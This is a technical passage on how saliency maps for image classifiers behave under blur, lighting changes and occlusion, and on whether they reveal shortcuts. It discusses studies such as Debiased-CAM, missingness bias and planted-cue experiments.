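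- **Black baseline:** the field gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and the symbol gets −1 × (0 − 0) = 0.
- **White baseline:** the field gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the symbol gets −1 × (0 − 1) = 1.

When a saliency method uses a baseline, the choice of baseline can determine which parts of an image are highlighted, even if the classifier depends on them equally. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this in a photograph of a killer whale, where a black baseline leaves the black parts of the animal unmarked. Any single-colour baseline does the same to parts of the image that match its colour.

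Saliency maps can also depend on how a program stores brightness. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that several methods gave much less importance to a watermark when small numbers, rather than large ones, represented bright pixels.

The alternatives to a single-colour baseline have their own faults. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. It is probably a poor choice for an already blurred photograph, which would be nearly identical to the baseline. Averaging over other photographs, as Expected Gradients does, avoids the blind spot, but according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) it overestimates the background. That paper proposes a rival method, so its illustration is not a neutral comparison. An engineer who suspects that the baseline is distorting the map can compute the map with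 both black and white baselines. If the weight moves from the field to the symbol, as in the example, the darkness of the pixels explains at least part of the original map.

### Motion blur on road signs

Sielemann and colleagues, in their paper on Synset Signset Germany, measured how saliency maps change when one condition varies at a time. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on real photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They then rendered three sets of test images, with no, medium and high motion blur. For each set, they computed Kernel SHAP maps and the pixel ratio, which is the share of positive attribution that falls on the sign.

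Sielemann and colleagues also computed a robustness score from a series of statistical tests that certify a level of robustness at a chosen confidence. Such tests usually compare a network's predictions before and after a disturbance. Here, they compared the predictions with the correct labels instead, so the score behaves much like accuracy.

| Motion blur | Pixel ratio | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
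| None | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| High | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Both numbers fall as the blur increases, but Sielemann and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. The shared trend does not by itself show that blur made the network rely on the background and that this reliance then caused its errors.

The table can't support this, because the blur may have caused both changes separately. In the toy model, anything that lowers o lowers both the sign's share and the score, even though the background only helps. A network misled by the background could produce the same three rows. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to put different backgrounds behind equally blurred signs and see whether the errors change.

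With only three levels of blur, any two quantities that fall at each step will appear closely related. The pixel ratio and the robustness score both fell at each step, but not in proportion. From no blur to medium blur, the ratio dropped by 0.11 and the score by only 0.02. From medium to high blur, the ratio dropped by 0.05 and the score by 0.04.

The size of the drop also suggests that the map moved mostly in pictures that the network still got right. If we treat the robustness score as an accuracy, high blur added about 6 errors per 100 pictures. The average pixel ratio fell by 0.16, but those six pictures would have lowered it by only about 0.06 even if their ratios had all gone from 1 to 0.

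Part of the drop may come from the measurement. The renderer makes the object mask from the scene before adding blur to the image, so a blurred sign probably extends past the edge of its mask. Any saliency on the part outside the mask then counts as background. Widening the mask by the length of the blur would show how much this matters.

### How far class activation maps drift

The most detailed study of this question is by Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*. They computed Grad-CAM maps, which they call class activation maps (CAMs), for pictures before and after a change in conditions, then measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the two maps. This correlation, which they call "CAM Faithfulness", is 1 if the maps rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one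 tends to be high where the other is low. It measures how closely a map resembles the map of the clean picture, not how well it shows what the classifier actually relied on.

One of their examples is a photograph of a man with a fish. With mild blur, the network was 98.8% confident in "fish" and the correlation was 0.81. With twice as much blur, "fish" was still the top class, at 39%, but the correlation was −0.31 and the map's weight was on the man rather than the fish. At the strongest blur, the network predicted "dog".

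The same happened across whole datasets, though not equally for every condition:

- **Blur** moved the maps a great deal, both in ordinary photographs of ten classes of object and in pictures from wearable cameras.
- **Colour temperature** moved them less. A shift towards orange had more effect than a shift towards blue, partly because it changes the pixel values more.
- **Day to night** also moved them, and more so as the pictures got darker.
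- **Snow, fog and frost** had a moderate effect in a pilot study, while brightness and contrast had hardly any.

The weak effect of brightness fits the toy model, in which uniform dimming does not change the shares. Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason: such changes keep the order of the pixel values and so have little effect on how a network adds up its activations. But they publish no figures for the pilot study, and a map that barely changes does not show whether accuracy fell. Mandal and colleagues' leaf classifier, for instance, lost most of its accuracy when they brightened the pictures strongly.

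The day-to-night test is also less clean than it sounds. The researchers had photographs of the same outdoor scene by day and by night, and they mixed them pixel by pixel:

mixed picture = (1 − ρ) · day + ρ · night

At ρ = 0.5 the image is a double exposure, with faint street lamps in a half-bright sky, rather than a picture of dusk. The network also predicted whether a scene was sunny or showed dawn or dusk. The correct answer for those labels can change between day and night, so a good map should change too.

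Networks with similar accuracy did not always show similar drift. Zhang and colleagues compared several network designs on blurred wearable-camera pictures and found that three of the newer ones had similar accuracy at each level of blur but noticeably different amounts of drift. When they retrained a network on pictures with shifted colours, it was about as accurate as the ordinary network, but its maps drifted further. An engineer therefore can't use drift to estimate lost accuracy, or the reverse.

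### Training a network to keep its map

Zhang and colleagues regard the drift as a fault and train against it. Their method, Debiased-CAM, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean pictures and compute its map M for each one.
2. Make altered copies of the pictures, for example with blur.
3. Train a second network on the altered copies. It has to predict the correct class y and also produce a map M̂ that resembles the clean map M.

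The second network minimises the loss

L = L_class(y, ŷ) + ω · L_map(M, M̂)

where ŷ is its prediction, L_map is the mean squared difference between the maps, and ω sets how much the map counts. The map has to be part of the network for this to work, so the researchers wrote the Grad-CAM calculation as extra layers that training can differentiate. One version also estimates how strong the blur is, so that a single network can handle all levels. Nobody has to label the important pixels by hand, but the method assumes that the clean maps are right. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people check this.

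On blurred wearable-camera pictures, retraining with class labels alone raised the correlation between the blurred and clean pictures' maps by less than 44%, while adding the map term to the loss raised it by up to 229%. Accuracy on the altered pictures also improved. *AR2* (2025) similarly aligns the maps of clean and corrupted pictures during training, but mainly to make the predictions more robust.

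Zhang and colleagues also had people rate the maps. In their first study, 32 participants marked the important parts of ten clean pictures on a grid. They then saw each picture at one of three levels of blur with three maps beside it: the clean picture's map, the corrected map and the uncorrected one. On blurred pictures, the clean map averaged 7.83 out of 10 for how well it represented the label. The corrected maps averaged 6.00 to 7.21 and the uncorrected ones 3.05 to 4.98, depending on the blur.

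The second study tested whether the maps helped. Each of 155 participants saw seven pictures, each with a label and one map, and estimated how likely each of ten labels was. With weak blur, they chose the wrong label in 18.2% of cases with the uncorrected map and 9.5% with the corrected one. The evidence for this large difference is modest, because the overall effect of map type on correct answers had a p-value of 0.043 and the researchers had set their threshold at 0.001. With strong blur, map type made no clear difference to the answers, but participants still rated the corrected maps as more helpful (0.60 against −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3).

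The researchers did not sample pictures at random but picked ones whose clean map lay on the object and whose uncorrected map, under strong blur, was visibly wrong. They also always showed the map for the correct label, even when the network's prediction for the blurred picture was wrong, because they were not studying how to debug errors. The results therefore show that people prefer maps that lie on the object and may recognise a blurred object more easily with them, but not that anyone could use a corrected map to find out why a classifier failed.

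### Does a corrected map describe the classifier?

Debiased-CAM's corrected map is a Grad-CAM map of the second network, computed from that network's own activations on the blurred picture, so it can describe that network but not the first. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that the drifted maps of the ordinary networks "truly reflect the model reasoning". If a car uses the ordinary network and it misreads a blurred sign, the drifted map is the relevant evidence.

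In the toy example, the shaded sign supplied 37.5% of the score. A corrected map that restored its share to 67% would look better, but it would remove the only evidence of the shadow, so the engineer would see the same map for the success and the failure.

The corrected map may not describe even the second network. Training rewards the network for producing a map that resembles M, which it might do without depending on the highlighted pixels in the same way. Its better accuracy is some evidence that it recovers useful information from the blurred object. A more direct test would be to cover the highlighted region and see whether the score falls, but the researchers only compare maps with other maps. They do warn that someone could retrain an unfair model's explanations to make it look fair.

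### Measuring whether a map is stable

A map is stable if it changes little when the picture changes. Researchers measure this in several ways, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a map scores six regions of a photograph, and a shadow then cuts the scores on the sign to 30%:

| Region | Good light | Shadow on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 5 | 1.5 |
| Border | 3 | 0.9 |
| White field | 2 | 0.6 |
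| Trees | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Rank correlation compares the order of the regions. If d is the change in a region's rank and n the number of regions, then

r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The trees move up two places, and the border and the field each move down one, so Σd² is 6 and r = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest regions that stay the same. For k = 3, the symbol and the border stay and the trees replace the field, so the overlap is 2/3 = 0.67. The ordinary correlation that Zhang and colleagues use gives 0.79.

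The background share more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.39, despite a high rank correlation of 0.83. Dimming the whole map evenly would give a score of 1 on all three measures, because none of them depends on the overall size of the saliency scores.

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) measure stability in *Is your explanation stable?* by adding noise to a picture many times and computing the standard deviation of each pixel's score. They also provide a test of whether a highlight is more than noise. If a pixel's median score is no higher than some threshold, its score in each noisy copy has at most an even chance of exceeding that threshold, so the probability that it does so in at least nine of ten copies is at most 11/1024, or about 1%. An engineer could use this test to check whether weight on the trees persists under camera noise before trying to explain it.

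The type of image seems to affect which conditions change a saliency map most. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares maps for images of blood cells with and without malaria parasites. In its Grad-CAM example, severe blur changed the map less than severe noise did, whereas Zhang and colleagues found large drift from blur and little from noise. The difference may arise because the blood-cell example shows a single cell with the parasite near the centre, and blur doesn't move it.

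### Why a stable map need not be faithful

A saliency map can be stable without containing any information about the classifier. For example, a program that highlighted the centre of every photograph would score 1 on every measure of stability. Gan and colleagues describe a less extreme case from earlier experiments, in which maps still highlighted edges after researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Edges often remain visible when brightness changes, so such maps could be very stable.

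*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three properties of saliency maps. Sensitivity is how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly, plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it identifies the pixels the model relies on. In the paper's tests, networks trained to withstand noise were not in general more explainable, although such networks tend to produce more plausible maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training on deliberately disturbed pictures made maps more stable under noise but could make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output.

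A faithful saliency map sometimes has to change even when the model's output doesn't. In good light, occlusion gives both cues a value of 0 in the either-cue model, min(1, o + b). When a shadow lowers o to 0.3, the score is still 1, because o + b is 1.3. But removing the trees now lowers the score to 0.3, so occlusion correctly raises their value from 0 to 0.7. The model now relies on the background in this photograph, and requiring the map to stay stable would hide that change.

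Gan and colleagues ask only that maps be similar when both the pictures and the outputs are similar. This is reasonable for camera noise. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) guarantees, for 12 methods, that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter a certified map. But this covers changes too small to see. Nightfall and fog change a photograph far more, and an engineer can't use such guarantees to work out what the map should look like afterwards.

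### Night, fog and rain in recent studies

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 isolate the effect of lighting on saliency maps. Most recent work on weather and light measures accuracy. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026), for example, tests bird classifiers on pictures with simulated rain, snow and darkness. Under light rain, drawn as thin grey lines, accuracy was 96.83% for large birds and 92.14% for small ones, and it fell as the rain got heavier. These figures don't show which part of the picture caused the drop.

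*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of light by sorting road sign photographs from the ten largest GTSRB classes into dark and bright sets. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy in this test, and training with a learned model of how brightness changes raised that by 10 to 20 percentage points. The gain suggests that brightness was a large part of the problem. However, the two sets contain different photographs, so background and sharpness may also differ.

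When recent studies do compute saliency maps, it is often for another purpose. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that start out blurred, pale and low in contrast, as they are for a newborn, and become clearer over time. The networks coped better with degraded pictures, but the Grad-CAM maps come from a different test, which used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Those maps show more weight on the shape, but not how the maps would change at dusk. Clark and colleagues did vary the lightness of whole pictures, though partly to add an artificial cue to the class.

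The closest example to the shaded toy sign is an illustration in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which compares ways of fooling a sign classifier, including casting a shadow on a speed limit sign. With the shadow, the Grad-CAM map stayed mostly on the relevant part of the sign but gained weight along the shadow's edge. That weight is still on the sign, so the pixel ratio would not flag it as a problem. This is only one picture, and an attacker chooses the shadow to cause an error, so a tree's shadow might well have a different effect. A renderer like the one behind Synset Signset Germany could settle the matter by producing a few hundred pairs of images, each showing the same sign in the same place with and without a tree's shadow.

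## What do saliency maps show when the object is partly hidden?

When an object is partly hidden, a classifier can fail for different reasons that can produce very similar saliency maps. For example, if a branch covers part of a road sign, the classifier may fail because part of the symbol is missing, because the leaves suggest another class, or because the surroundings now affect the prediction more than what remains of the sign.

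In this field, "occlusion" can mean a real obstruction that the classifier has to handle, such as a branch across a sign, or a probe that an engineer adds to a photograph. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, slid a grey square over photographs to find out how much each covered region contributed to the original photograph's score. The classifier receives only pixels, with nothing to mark the square as a probe, so it processes the square like any other object in the scene. The probe can therefore cause the same kinds of error as a branch.

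### What a branch does to the evidence

Suppose a sign warns of children, and each half of it adds 2 points to the score for "children" and 1 point to the score for "wildlife crossing". In front of a plain wall, "children" wins by 4 to 2. In front of trees that add 0.5 points to "children" and 2 points to "wildlife crossing", it still wins, by 4.5 to 4. Then a branch covers the right half of the sign:

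| Scene | "Children" | "Wildlife crossing" | Map for the winning class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall behind the sign, branch adds nothing | 2 | 1 | Visible half 100% |
| Trees behind the sign, branch adds nothing | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Visible half 33%, trees 67% |
| Wall behind the sign, branch adds 2 to "wildlife crossing" | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Visible half 33%, branch 67% |

When a neutral branch hides half the sign and the background is a wall, all the evidence comes from the visible half, and the classifier still gives the right answer. When there are trees behind the sign, the background determines the answer, although the trees contribute no more evidence than they did when the whole sign was visible. In the last scene, the evidence for the wrong class comes from the branch itself.

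In a real photograph, the leaves of the trees and the branch are often side by side, so one cell of a coarse map may contain both. An object mask doesn't necessarily help. If the mask outlines the whole sign, including the half behind the branch, weight on the branch counts as weight on the sign, and the last scene has a pixel ratio of 1.0. If the mask covers only the visible half, the same map has a ratio of 0.33.

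A saliency map also can't highlight the hidden part of an object. In the scene with trees, the classifier would choose "children" if the branch weren't hiding half of the sign, but an engineer who sees only the visible parts highlighted is likely to blame the trees.

When little of the object is visible, the surrounding scene may be the best evidence available, so a developer might not want to stop the classifier from using it. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) uses scene context deliberately.

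### Leaves, rubble and snow

In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) laid irregular masks over photographs of 196 types of car and filled the masks with either plain grey or cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. A classifier trained only on unobstructed cars lost accuracy under every kind of cover, but lost more under vegetation and rubble than under smoke or grey. A grey mask hides as much of the car as a vegetation mask of the same shape, so the extra errors must come from what the cover looks like.

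Gijzen and colleagues also computed maps with a relative of Grad-CAM. When grey masks hid part of the car, the maps highlighted the parts still visible. When vegetation or rubble hid it, the maps often highlighted the cover instead. They show a few examples but don't report how often this happened. Their classifier is a vision transformer, in which the token for a leafy patch can hold information about the car. The difference in accuracy is therefore better evidence of distraction than the maps.

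This result led them to a remedy, a program that finds patches unlike anything in clean photographs of cars, paints them grey, and picks a network trained for roughly that amount of grey. The area under the curve of accuracy against the amount of cover was 18.5 points higher than with standard training on covered pictures, and 23.7 points higher than with training on clean pictures alone. Since the method changes both the picture and the network, it is unclear from these figures how much the grey paint contributed.

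Scattered cover seems to do more harm than solid cover. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports that the area under the curve for four CLIP-type models was between 44.1% and 62.2% with simulated snow and rain, and between 59.3% and 81.1% with solid bars, grids and blacked-out areas. In each model, the best result with scattered cover was at least 10 percentage points below the worst result with solid cover. The researchers ran each test only once, but the gap is large and consistent. A likely reason is that snowflakes touch nearly every patch of the image, while a solid bar leaves some patches intact. An engineer who covers a sign with one grey square at a time is therefore using a fairly mild kind of cover, and she learns little about how the classifier will cope with snow or leaves.

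### A class score at every position

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, examined what happens to the scores in the background when something covers the object. Most modern image classifiers end with a grid of N cells, each of which holds a list of numbers hᵢ. Global average pooling averages these lists into one, and the network then computes the score of class c as a weighted sum of the averaged numbers. Averaging first or last makes no difference to a weighted sum:

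S_c = w_c · [(1/N) · Σᵢ hᵢ] + b_c = (1/N) · Σᵢ (w_c · hᵢ + b_c)

The image's score is exactly the average of N local scores, and a program can find the highest-scoring class in each cell without retraining the network. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, this grid covers all classes at once.

The grid can reveal errors caused by averaging the cell scores. Suppose 2 of 49 cells contain the visible corner of a children sign and score 20 for "children", while 30 cells contain trees and score 2 for "wildlife crossing". All other scores are 0. The averages are 40/49 = 0.8 for "children" and 60/49 = 1.2 for "wildlife crossing", so the network predicts "wildlife crossing" even though the cells on the sign favor "children". Karjauv found some evidence of this in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Five networks classified only 3.8% to 23.3% of these pictures correctly,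 but the right class scored highest in at least one cell in 30.6% to 56.9% of them. This test is lenient because one cell anywhere in the picture is enough.

Karjauv then took ordinary ImageNet pictures with boxes around the labelled objects and measured "background activation", the share of pictures in which the labelled class scores highest in at least one cell outside the boxes. This was measured first with the object visible and again with everything inside the boxes covered.

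| Network | Background activation, object visible | Background activation, object covered |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Swin and MaxViT use self-attention, which spreads information across the picture, while the other three networks are convolutional. In Swin and MaxViT, the object's class appeared somewhere in the background of about nine pictures in ten, and in most of these it disappeared along with the object. Much of the apparent background evidence evidently came from the object itself. If a map of such a network highlights the trees behind a sign, the highlighted area may only hold information that came from the sign.

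For a few classes, covering the object made almost no difference. Background activation for "basketball" was between 96% and 98% in three networks, and for "bearskin", the tall fur hat of some guards, it was 96% and 98% in two. After looking at the pictures, Karjauv suggests that the networks use players and courts to identify the ball, and military uniforms to identify the hat. The figure for "web site" was 100% in five networks, but that may simply be because the area outside the box in a screenshot is probably still part of a web site.

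### The garden spider

For some classes, covering the object increased the class's activation in the background. With ResNet-50, it rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider. An obvious explanation is that the habitat is also evidence for the animal, but the visible animal normally suppresses this evidence.

Karjauv tested this explanation on one photograph of a garden spider in its web. In the original, the cells on the animal gave "garden spider" and the cells on the web gave "spider web". With a mask over the spider, some of the web cells switched to "garden spider", as if the network were inferring the hidden spider from its web. Karjauv then had an image generator remove the spider and fill in the gap, and laid the same mask over the result:

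| | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Spider in the picture | Web cells give "spider web" | Some web cells switch to "garden spider" |
| Spider removed by the generator | Web cells give "spider web" | Some web cells switch to "garden spider" |

Removing the spider did not cause the switch in class, but adding the mask did, even when the spider was already gone. A mask of a different colour had the same effect. In this picture, the web alone does not explain the switch, and the artificial mask seems to have caused it.

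The network classified the whole photograph as "garden spider" both with and without the mask. An engineer who looked only at that classification would probably have concluded that the web was enough for the network to recognise the spider. Karjauv does not settle what caused the switch and stresses that it occurred in a single picture. The switch might have to do with the mask's unnatural edge, which affects neighbouring cells in a convolutional network.

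### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of distortion missingness bias. An engineer can delete a word from a sentence, but she can't leave a hole in a photograph. She has to put something in the hole, and a black or grey patch in the middle of a scene is unlike the pictures on which the classifier trained. The drop in score that she measures therefore has two parts:

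S(x) − S(x with patch) = [S(x) − S(x without R)] + [S(x without R) − S(x with patch)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the information in region R, which she wants to measure. The second is the effect of the patch itself. Suppose a grey square over the trees lowers the score for "children" from 3 to 1, but the score without any trees would be 2.8. The trees then contributed only 0.2 points, and the square's odd appearance accounts for the other 1.8. Her map would show the trees as ten times as important as they are.

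Jain and colleagues removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet pictures to measure the effect. When they blacked out half of each picture at random, ResNet-50 mostly predicted a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble a photograph with black squares. The network's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient squares first, so the loss of important regions can't be the main reason for the changes. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions had little to do with its content.

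LIME covers parts of the image with patches of a fill colour, and its maps depend heavily on which colour is used. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked regions. The maps for two colours agreed hardly more than two random maps would. Blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed the network's answers no faster than blacking out random ones. Because this test uses black patches too, either the maps were bad or the effect of the patches hid any difference between good and bad maps.

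The same problem may help explain why random removal beat targeted removal in the leaf test by Mandal and colleagues. A leaf with pixels missing all over may look less like the network's training images than a leaf with one compact hole.

The bias can favour one particular class. In an example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on clean pictures:

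Bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

Here q_c is the share of masked images that the network assigns to class c, and p_c is the share of clean ones. If the network labels half of the clean scans healthy but 90% of the masked scans, the bias is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2) = 0.37. The bias is 0 if the shares stay the same, but that doesn't prove that the patches are harmless, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

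### Blurring, inpainting and dropping tokens

Changing the fill colour doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues got similar results whether they used the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel.

Blurring the region avoids hard-edged squares of a colour that doesn't belong in the image. It reduced the bias in ResNets but did not remove it, and a blurred region still contains information. Jain and colleagues could roughly tell what some pictures showed even after blurring them completely. A warning sign keeps its red border and triangular outline under moderate blur, so the drop in score would understate how much the classifier relies on the sign.

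Inpainting replaces the region with realistic content, as in the garden spider test, so the result depends on what the generator paints. If it replaces a deer sign with more trees, the new trees may themselves raise the score for "wildlife crossing". Averaging the score over many plausible fillings makes the result depend less on any one of them, but requires many more images. Sridhar and colleagues warn that these methods are often complex and can introduce artefacts.

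With a vision transformer, an engineer can leave the region out altogether, because each token records its patch's position and the attention layers can process any number of tokens. Deleting the unwanted patches' tokens before the first attention layer prevents them from passing on any information. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer tested this way mostly kept the same prediction, or switched to a related class, even when large parts of the picture were missing. Its LIME maps were also much better than random maps at identifying which removals would change its predictions. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples, in which transformers still classify pictures correctly after losing tokens, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions.

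An incomplete set of tokens is also unfamiliar to a network that trained on complete ones. This apparently matters little, because the transformer's behaviour hardly changed when Jain and colleagues retrained it with half of its tokens missing. Dropping tokens removes whole patches, so the engineer loses a strip of the sign if the edge of the region cuts through a patch. The engineer also can't use this method to diagnose a convolutional network. Painting the patches black instead of deleting their tokens is less effective. Jain and colleagues found that it left the transformer more biased than dropping tokens did, though still much less biased than a ResNet. The remaining bias can matter, since the network that missed the tumour was a vision transformer with black patches.

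For a convolutional network, one option is to retrain it on images with random black squares, so that its training data includes them. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, this made ResNet-50's LIME maps clearly better than random ones. But as with Debiased-CAM, the maps then describe only the retrained network, not the original.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct only its outputs. Their method, MCal, replaces the list of class scores z for a masked picture with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected scores for masked pictures match the network's predictions for the clean ones. In their tests on medical data, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. However, the aim of the correction is questionable when masking is used as a probe. If the mask covers the tumour, the prediction should change, but MCal learns from such pictures to restore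 "tumour". A perfect correction by this standard would erase the drop in score that the engineer wants to measure.

### Covering the whole object

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested how well 32 networks could classify pictures from the background alone. They took 31,801 ImageNet pictures in which the object filled between 5% and 70% of the area and covered the object with a white patch. Of the seven networks they list in detail, the weakest, ResNet-18, chose the right class for 0.89% of the pictures, and the strongest for 5.88%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

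Sehwag and colleagues conclude that more powerful networks make more use of the background. But they also found that these networks lost less accuracy when a white or textured background replaced the original, so a network can apparently get better at using the background while depending on it less.

The rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may have other causes. Sehwag and colleagues note that the boxes in ImageNet are incomplete. In a picture of many ants, for instance, some ants may remain visible because they have no box. The researchers assume that this affects all networks equally, but a better network is probably also better at recognising the remaining ants. It may also be less easily confused by a white patch.

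The patch may have hidden some of the reliance on the background. When Bersch and colleagues painted objects out in 2026, six models still classified 13.3% of the pictures correctly on average. Their models and pictures were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is in the direction we would expect from missingness bias.

### When a few pixels are enough

An engineer might expect a classifier to become unsure when only a sliver of the sign is visible. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks can be very confident with almost nothing to go on. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a smallest possible set of pixels S for which

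f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the network's confidence in class c, τ is a threshold such as 0.99, and x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S set to the average colour. The program starts with the full picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, Carter and colleagues found that classifiers needed on average fewer than 5% of an image's pixels, or about 50 scattered dots, to reach 99% confidence. Four people shown such dots named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and many of these pixels lay outside the object, such as on the plate rim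 and table for a pizza, or in the sky for a traffic light.

A picture with 95% of its pixels masked is a very strange input, so the confidence might be another product of missingness bias. To check this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels. These networks reached 92.49% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 92.52% for networks given full pictures. When the 5% was chosen at random, accuracy was 50.25%. They conclude that the selected pixels carry real information about the class.

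The experiment leaves some room for doubt because the first network chose the dots to support its own answer, so their arrangement may reveal that answer. The subsets were also specific to the network that chose them. One ResNet-18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way on full pictures, managed only 25.8% on them.

Even if the information is real, the network may not rely on a sufficient subset of the image when given the full picture. In the either-cue model, for example, the trees are sufficient but not necessary while the sign is visible. Likewise, the sky around a traffic light may be enough for Inception v3 without being necessary. The sky matters when a lorry hides the light, because the network may then still predict a traffic light with 90% confidence, and the engineer can't tell from that number that the light was hidden.

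## How often do saliency maps miss a shortcut or report a false one?

Both rates depend on the cue, the saliency method and what the engineer already suspects. When researchers planted a shortcut, maps usually marked a small, visible cue such as a tag, but they did much worse with a blurred background. The maps also tended to mark the tag for networks that ignored it. These experiments are more informative than success stories like the copyright tag in the horse pictures, because the researchers established what each network relied on before looking at any maps.

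### Planting a shortcut

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a cue that has nothing to do with the task and add it to the training images of one class.
2. Train one network on the altered images and another on ordinary ones.
3. Add the cue to new images to check which network relies on it.
4. Compute maps for both networks and compare them with the known answer.

The third step is necessary because a network may ignore a planted cue if the object itself already predicts the class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance with a "spurious score". They started with images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class. They then added the cue and counted how many images switched to that class:

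spurious score = (images that switch to the cue's class) / (all images tested)

If a hospital tag changes a network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious (here, "faulty") if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal (here, "sound") if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The experiment compares only these clear cases, and many real classifiers probably fall in between.

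### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used these cues in three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each condition they trained five networks from different random starts. The saliency methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

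To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

- **Known shortcut:** the faulty network's map of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value means that the map reveals the shortcut.
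- **Cause for concern:** the faulty network's map of a clean image, against the sound network's map of the same image. A high value means that the faulty network looks normal as long as the cue is absent.
- **False alarm:** the sound network's map of an image with the cue, against the faulty network's map of it. A high value means that a sound network can look faulty.
- **False alarm against the ideal map:** the sound network's map of an image with the cue, against the map that marks only the cue.

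These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

| Cue | Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag | False alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur | Known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
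| Blur | Cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur | False alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it, somewhat less strongly, when the network did not. There was hardly any difference in the dog pictures, where the gradient maps of sound networks had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for a faulty network, and those of faulty networks had a similarity of 0.71. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

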